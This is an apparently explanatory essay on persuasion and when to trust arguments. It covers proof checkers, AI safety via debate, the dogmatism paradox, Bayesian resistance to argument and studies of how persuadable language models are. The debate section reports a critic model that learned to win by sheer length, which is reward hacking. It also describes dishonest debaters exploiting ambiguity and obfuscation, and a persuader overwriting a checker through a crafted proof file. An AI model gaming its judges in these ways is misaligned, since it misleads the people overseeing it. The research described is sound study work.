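The formal claim has to mean what the listener thinks it means. Suppose a company proves that its program always returns a customer's bills in date order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The checker would be right to accept the proof, but a customer who concluded that the program sorts her bills would be mistaken. Claims in ordinary language are even easier to misuse. Barnes and Christiano had people debate in front of judges and found, as they report in *Debate update*, that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning suited him.

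The axioms also have to be true. Suppose somebody writing axioms for the whole numbers includes the rule that if a × c = b × c, then a = b. The rule looks harmless but is false when c is 0. Since 1 × 0 = 2 × 0, a persuader can use the rule to prove that 1 = 2. Every step follows from the axioms, so the checker accepts the proof. Because a contradiction implies every claim, the persuader can then prove anything.

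In an interactive proof, the persuader must not be able to foresee the listener's random choices. If he had known that she would replace x with 7, he could have answered (12x + 20)/13 instead of 2x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 also add up to 4, but it equals 8 at x = 7, so she would have accepted his false claim. Some programs calculate their "random" numbers from their start time, and a persuader who knew that time could calculate the same numbers.

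Finally, the checker has to work as its designers intended. A program that stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits may drop any digits that don't fit, and so calculate that 65,536 × 65,536 = 0. A persuader who noticed this could get the checker to accept a false claim. They might even write a proof file that exploits a fault in the checker to overwrite the checker's instructions. An ordinary input would then have made the kind of direct physical change that usually requires an engineer.

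Even if the checker meets all these conditions, soundness doesn't limit how a listener's credences move on open questions. A persuader can steer the listener's credence in an unsettled claim x by announcing well-chosen theorems of the form "x implies t", all of which a perfect checker would accept.

She may escape this steering if the proof reveals that t is a theorem. But Goldreich and colleagues showed that, if secure encryption is possible, a persuader with a short written proof can convince her that the proof exists without teaching her anything else she couldn't have worked out herself. He could use this method, called a zero-knowledge proof, to convince her that "x implies t" is a theorem without letting her see that t is a theorem too.

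### Two persuaders before a weaker judge

Most claims that people argue about have no formal statement, so some researchers have tried giving the listener a second persuader instead. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed training AI systems by having two debate in front of a human judge who couldn't answer the question alone. One debater breaks an argument into parts and the other chooses which part to dispute, until they reach something simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and his colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any claim in PSPACE. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit with a million components could answer the question, it is enough for the judge to read 23 binary digits of the debate.

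Perfect play may be impossible, however. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, his opponent splits the range in that claim in two and makes the same kind of claim about each half. The claim that the judge finally checks will almost always be true. A lie in an ordinary argument can stay hidden in one step out of millions, whereas a lie in the interactive proof about formulas leads to a wrong total for nearly every number the listener might choose.

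*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the opponent answer with probabilities. If he knows that one of ten steps is false but can't tell which, he gives each step a 1/10 chance of being false. To score, the first debater must show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can then win on average against false arguments, using computing power comparable to the first debater's. The method guarantees success for a true argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its steps would barely affect its conclusion, so the judge may reject some correct arguments that are more sensitive to such changes. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

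Experiments with human judges have had modest results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments about unfamiliar technologies. In one, one copy of a language model argued for a true statement and another for a false one. Reading the debate raised the proportion of people who chose the true statement from 41 to 58 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, the proportion went from 51 to 49 per cent.

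Style can also affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening facts. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong, although no device had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device changed at least one language model's verdict, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller.

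Results with language models as judges depend on the models and the rules. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker model judged correct. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with a critic that argued against its answers. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers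 better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

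## When it is rational to refuse an argument

People often reject arguments in which they can find no flaw. Someone who reads a well-written case that the pyramids are 12,000 years old may have no answer to it and still not believe it. Her refusal may be reasonable, though it looks like prejudice, and it may even follow from Bayes' rule.

### The dogmatism paradox

In a talk in 1972, the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that people should ignore all evidence against anything they know. Gilbert Harman introduced it to other philosophers in print the following year. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes Kripke's version step by step. Suppose a woman reads in the *Times* that Arsenal beat Chelsea last night, and so knows that Arsenal won. The argument then goes as follows:

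1. If she knows one thing, knows that it implies another, and infers the second from the first, she knows the second.
2. If Arsenal won, any evidence that they didn't is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She knows that Arsenal won, and she knows that step 2 is true.
4. So she knows that any evidence against an Arsenal win is misleading.
5. If she knows that a certain kind of action would have a certain result, and all she cares about is avoiding that result, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
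6. Accepting evidence against an Arsenal win would cost her a true belief. If that is all she wants to avoid, she should resolve not to let any such evidence influence her.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. In a passage that *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* (2022) quotes, he says that someone who gets further evidence may no longer know that it is misleading. If the woman opens the *Guardian* and reads that the match was a draw, she stops knowing that Arsenal won, so she has no reason to dismiss the report.

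Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. Before the woman opens the *Guardian*, she still knows that Arsenal won. Harman's reply does not explain why she shouldn't throw the paper away unread, or take a pill that would prevent her from changing her mind.

In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) points out that the woman has a reason to avoid the *Guardian* only if she thinks it might contradict the *Times*. If she considers both papers reliable, she expects them to report the same result. If she thinks the *Guardian* may well report a draw, she already has a reason to doubt the *Times*. In ordinary cases, then, a person who is entitled to a belief doesn't expect to meet evidence that would overturn it, and so has no reason to avoid evidence.

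Suppose someone lifts a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kg, and is entitled to believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. A friend offers to tell her whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. She thinks it might, and if it does, she will have to give up her belief that it weighs less than 18 kg. Since she thinks that belief is true, she seems to risk losing a truth for no gain. Salow replies that the friend's answer will change her mind only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. Supposing that it does, she isn't entitled to be sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so she isn't entitled to assume that giving up the belief would be a loss.

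Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, another philosopher, found a gap in Harman's reply involving weak evidence. Suppose a stranger on a bus says he thinks the match was a draw, though he isn't sure. His remark is too weak to destroy the woman's knowledge that Arsenal won, so she can infer that the remark is misleading. It seems obvious that people may disregard evidence they know to be misleading, but it also seems that she should become slightly less confident. *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson, 2024) explains that Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Harman's defenders must give up the first claim, and that this is a serious drawback.

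Simpson tries to keep both by denying step 4. A student whose teacher has announced an exam for tomorrow knows that there will be one. But she also realises that if a reliable friend told her the exam was off, she could not reasonably dismiss what he said. Simpson argues that because she realises this, she cannot know in advance that all such evidence would be misleading. This describes how sensible people think, but it is hard to reconcile with step 1. Evidence against a truth is misleading by definition, so the student seems able to infer from what she knows that any evidence against the exam is misleading.

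Credences make the problem easier. If the woman's credence in an Arsenal win is 0.98, she may count as knowing it while allowing a small chance that the stranger is right. His remark might then lower her credence to 0.97. Salow avoids this solution because it requires other controversial claims, for example about how far knowledge should guide decisions. But anyone who already thinks in credences can accept it without giving up much.

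*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts Kripke's conclusion instead. It argues that ignoring counter-evidence is not irrational for someone who knows the truth and cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It also distinguishes two meanings of "should". In one, a sick woman should drink a cup of medicine that would cure her, even if she has no idea what the cup contains. In the same sense, someone who knows a truth should perhaps ignore the evidence against it, though people who are wrong often feel just as sure as people who know.

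### Arguments with no visible flaw

Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that a person can know that an argument is misleading even after she has studied it, found each step convincing and failed to find a flaw. On his account, to be open-minded towards the argument she would have to be willing, in those circumstances, to become less confident that its conclusion is false. He concludes that people often should not be open-minded towards arguments against what they know.

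It is sometimes clearly rational to reject an argument without finding its flaw. A pupil who can't find the mistake in a supposed proof that 1 = 2 should still be sure that 1 and 2 are different numbers, because she has much better reason to believe this than to trust her ability to spot every error in algebra.

Failing to find a flaw in an argument is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the person was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.999 in a claim, and hears an argument that is sound if the claim is false and flawed if it is true. If she finds 30 per cent of flaws, her probability of finding none is 0.7 when the argument is flawed and 1 when it is sound. If she finds none, her credence should fall only to 0.9986. An expert who starts with the same credence, finds 99 per cent of flaws and also finds none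 here should drop to about 0.91. So an amateur can sometimes be right to stay almost unmoved by an argument that ought to worry an expert.

The best objection to Fantl is that his permission to dismiss arguments you know are wrong doesn't help the people who need guidance. In the 1840s, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis argued that doctors were carrying a fatal fever to women in childbirth on their unwashed hands. Many of his colleagues were sure he was wrong. Fantl can say that they didn't know this, because Semmelweis was right, and so they were never entitled to dismiss his argument. But a doctor deciding how seriously to take Semmelweis could not have used Fantl's view to find out whether he knew that Semmelweis was wrong.

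The calculation has the same weakness, because it justifies keeping the belief only if the woman's initial credence of 0.999 was reasonable. People who are wrong about one in ten of the things they feel certain of should start at 0.9. Failing to find a flaw in the argument would then lower the amateur's credence to about 0.86 and the expert's to about 0.08.

### Learned helplessness about arguments

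Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, defends refusal even for listeners who know nothing about the subject. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes. Alexander found Velikovsky convincing, then his critics, and then the replies to the critics. Other eccentric historians persuaded him just as easily, although their theories contradicted one another. He decided to stop trusting his sense of being convinced and to believe what professional archaeologists said.

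In what psychologists call "learned helplessness", an animal stops trying to escape because its earlier attempts all failed. Alexander thinks many people have sensibly given up acting on clever arguments for a similar reason. If false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that its conclusion is true.

Suppose a persuader is so skilled that he can find a convincing argument for 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. A listener who knows this gives one of his claims a credence of 0.10 before he begins:

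| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He convinces her | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| He fails to convince her | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.053 |

She is applying Bayes' rule correctly when she admits that the argument is convincing but hardly changes her mind, though an onlooker might call her stubborn. She expected a convincing argument whether or not the claim was true, so getting one tells her very little. She isn't totally immune to persuasion, since her credence would have fallen by almost half if the persuader had failed.

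She would do very badly by giving in. Suppose 90 of her hundred opinions are true, and the persuader argues against all hundred. He will find convincing arguments against about 81 of the true opinions and 9 or 10 of the false ones. If she changes her mind each time, she will have only 18 or 19 true opinions, instead of the 90 she would keep by never yielding.

She will also keep all ten false ones, which is the main objection to Alexander's policy. Someone who always follows it can never learn from an argument that she was wrong. The policy also relies on other people not following it. Deferring to archaeologists works because archaeologists change their minds when one of them makes a good case. If everyone in the profession had learned helplessness, they would keep whatever they happened to believe.

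The calculation doesn't support such a general policy, because the two percentages depend on the listener as well as the persuader. Suppose an archaeologist would find arguments convincing for 80 per cent of true claims in her field but only 5 per cent of false ones. A convincing argument should then raise her credence from 0.10 to 0.64. She can follow the same rule and still be open to argument about pottery but nearly immovable about monetary policy.

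The calculation also covers only the listener's sense of being convinced. If the persuader shows her a document she can verify, she has also learned about the document. She should ask how likely he was to have such a document to show if his claim were false, as she would with any evidence selected by a persuader.

### Good's theorem

Even if a listener would be right not to change her mind, she might still do better to listen. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an ideal Bayesian never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides. Her expected utility is the average of how good each possible outcome would be for her, weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

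Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car. She has a credence of 0.7 that it is sound. Buying it would be worth $1,000 to her if it is sound and would cost her $2,000 if it isn't. On average she would gain $100, so she is inclined to buy. A mechanic then offers to inspect it for nothing. He reports a fault in 80 per cent of faulty cars and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of sound ones. For a thousand such cars, the results are as follows:

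| Mechanic's report | Sound cars | Faulty cars | Total gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 630 | 60 | $510,000 |
| Fault | 70 | 240 | −$410,000 |

If she ignored the mechanic and bought every car, she would still gain $100,000 in total, or $100 per car. But she can now avoid a loss of $410,000 by refusing the cars in the second row, which raises her average gain to $510 per car offered.

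The general proof compares choosing after seeing the evidence with choosing without it. A Bayesian who looks at the evidence can still do whatever she would have done otherwise, so looking can't reduce her expected gain. It increases that gain if some possible result would make another option better. Expected gain therefore gives her no reason to avoid an argument, even one from a persuader she distrusts.

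The theorem has several assumptions, and each of them sometimes fails:

- **The evidence is free.** Listening takes time, and nobody could study every theory about the pyramids.
- **Looking changes nothing else.** A seller who hears that the mechanic approved the car may raise the price.
- **She cares only about the results of her decision.** Someone who reads the last page of a detective story first may regret it, although she has learned something true.
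- **The evidence is true.** Salow notes that Good's argument requires her to be certain that she won't take in any falsehoods as evidence.
- **She will condition on what she learns and choose accordingly.** The woman with a hundred opinions could expect to lose most of her true ones if she knew that she would yield to every convincing argument. She would do better not to listen.

The last assumption explains how Good and Alexander can both be right. Good shows that a perfect reasoner should hear the persuader out and then barely change her mind. But a person who can't help being convinced may reasonably refuse to listen at all, just as someone who always overspends at auctions may stay home.

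### Trying to bias one's own evidence

Listeners may be able to protect themselves by choosing what to hear, but Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that a rational person who knows what she is doing can't use this method to persuade herself of whatever she likes. The argument applies to a method suggested by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone who wants to believe in God reads books by believers and avoids books by atheists.

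He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the inquirer herself expects it, on average, to increase how strongly her evidence supports the claim. He excludes methods that rely on poor reasoning, such as printing the case for one side in a handsome font and the case against it in Comic Sans. He also excludes plans that rely on forgetting, such as asking a friend to say in a year that one is popular, hoping to have forgotten the request by then.

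Suppose a woman who accepts evolution wants to doubt it, so she picks a creationist book instead of a biology textbook. She expects the book to contain some facts that are awkward for evolution, and her confidence in evolution already allows for them. If the book is about as impressive as she expected, her confidence should stay the same. If it is less impressive, her confidence should rise. The book should lower her confidence only if it is more impressive than she expected, so she can't expect in advance that reading it will make her doubt evolution.

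Choosing when to stop doesn't help either. Suppose she wants to believe that a coin favours heads, and decides to toss it until heads outnumber tails. If the coin is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, she is certain to reach that point eventually, but the result may not support the conclusion she wants. Heads on the first toss is mild evidence of a bias, but if she has to wait for 50 heads and 49 tails, that series is about six times as probable with a fair coin as with a biased one.

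Parfit's method works on many people, but Salow thinks it succeeds only because they fail to allow for how they selected the evidence. If he is right, a Bayesian is close to immune on average. He also shows that this result depends on the access principle, which philosophers dispute. According to this principle, a person's evidence always settles what her evidence includes and what it doesn't.

An example adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson shows what happens if the principle fails. A woman looks at a one-handed clock with no markings, and can judge the hand's position only to within a minute. On one view, her evidence is the most precise claim about the hand that she can reliably get right. If the hand points to 53, her evidence is that it is between 52 and 54, and if it points to 52, that it is between 51 and 53. But she can't tell which of these is her evidence, because knowing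 this would tell her exactly where the hand is.

Now suppose she would like to believe that she is popular, and gives this a credence of 0.5. She asks a friend who knows the truth to set the hand to 53 if she is popular. Otherwise, he is to toss a coin and set it to 52 or 54. She then looks at the clock:

- If she is popular, the hand is at 53. She can't rule out any of the three positions, so her credence stays at 0.5.
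- If she is unpopular, the hand is at 52 or 54. She can rule out one of the two positions that would mean she is unpopular, but she can't rule out 53. Her credence in being popular rises to 2/3.

Looking never lowers her confidence that she is popular, and raises it only when she is unpopular. It can also cost her money. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she is popular. She wouldn't buy it before looking. Afterwards, she will buy it only if her credence has risen to 2/3, in which case she is unpopular and loses 60 cents. Good's theorem also fails here, because her evidence was free and true but she would have done better without it.

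Salow thinks it is absurd that anyone could reassure herself this way, and concludes that the description of her evidence must be wrong. He suggests that her evidence depends on her best guess about the hand, and she can know what that guess is. If the hand is at 52, she may well guess 51. That would rule out 53, and she would learn that she is unpopular.

He proves that, for an idealised reasoner, biased inquiry is possible if and only if the access principle can fail. He admits that accepting the principle is radical, and that some people will prefer to conclude that biased inquiry is possible. One reason to reject the principle is that a rational person can hold a false belief. If only truths count as evidence, that belief isn't part of her evidence, but she may be unable to tell that it isn't.

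Salow's idealised reasoner also knows every logical consequence of her beliefs and never thinks of a new possibility. Real listeners encounter theorems they hadn't foreseen and interpretations they hadn't considered, so the proof does not show that they are safe from persuaders who exploit these.

### Resistance and openness in language models

A listener can go wrong by accepting bad arguments or by rejecting good ones, and it is easy to avoid one mistake by making the other. For example, a program that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on any test of resistance to misinformation, but it would also reject every good argument for changing its answer.

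Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) that training language models only to resist persuasion made them worse at accepting good corrections, and that training them only to accept it made them easier to mislead. They then generated branching dialogues between models and trained on examples of both resisting and accepting, rewarding a model for changing its answer when it should and keeping it otherwise. This gave the best overall results on tests that mixed good and bad persuasion. It also helped when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question together. Without the training, the pair's success depended heavily on which model spoke first.

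*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily models change their minds in conversation. One model argued for a claim, and another rated its own agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) after each exchange. The study used 961 claims about matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell laboratory-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. It scored each change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 2 to 4 counted as two-thirds.

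When the persuader could make up to four attempts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were over 50 per cent more resistant to false answers than the next most resistant model, but they were more flexible about matters of opinion. Most persuaders had their greatest effect in their first two attempts. When Bozdag and colleagues later added newer models, o4-mini was both the most persuasive and the hardest to persuade. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rankings matter less than the method.

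The ratings don't always measure a change of mind. In one conversation, a model had to argue that a watched pot never boils. The other model pointed out that watching a pot doesn't affect the water, and the two gradually agreed that the wait only feels longer. The second model then reported that it completely supported the claim. When the researchers repeated the original claim and asked for a final verdict, the model completely opposed it. Human annotators read 125 conversations and judged whether a model supported the claim, opposed it or was neutral. Their judgments matched the models' reports about 76 per cent of the time.

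The experiment also tested resistance only to false answers, not willingness to accept true ones. A simple calculation with two imaginary models shows why both matter. Suppose somebody challenges every answer, offering a false correction when the model is right and a true one when it is wrong:

| | Accepts false corrections | Accepts true corrections | Final accuracy if it starts at 60% | Final accuracy if it starts at 95% |
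|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 10% | 12% | 59% | 86% |
| Open model | 30% | 90% | 78% | 71% |

The open model is three times as easy to mislead as the stubborn one, but it does much better if it starts with many mistakes. The stubborn model does better if it starts out nearly always right. The best level of resistance therefore depends on how reliable the listener already is and how well she can tell good corrections from bad ones.

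### People facing a stronger persuader

People may soon routinely encounter AI systems that are better at arguing than anyone they have met. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and others, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The systems were more persuasive than the debaters, and almost three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

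These results do not show that the people who changed their minds were unreasonable. A persuader may succeed by giving better reasons, and donating to a good cause is not a mistake. But the experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that listeners can't count on a single AI adviser to make them more accurate.

Bayes' rule implies that a convincing argument is weak evidence if the persuader can argue convincingly for false claims almost as often as for true ones. Suppose an ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. If he convinces a listener whose credence in a claim was 0.10, her credence should rise to about 0.18. If a machine can do the same for 98 per cent of true claims and 96 per cent of false ones, her credence should rise only to about 0.102, even though the machine will convince her more often.
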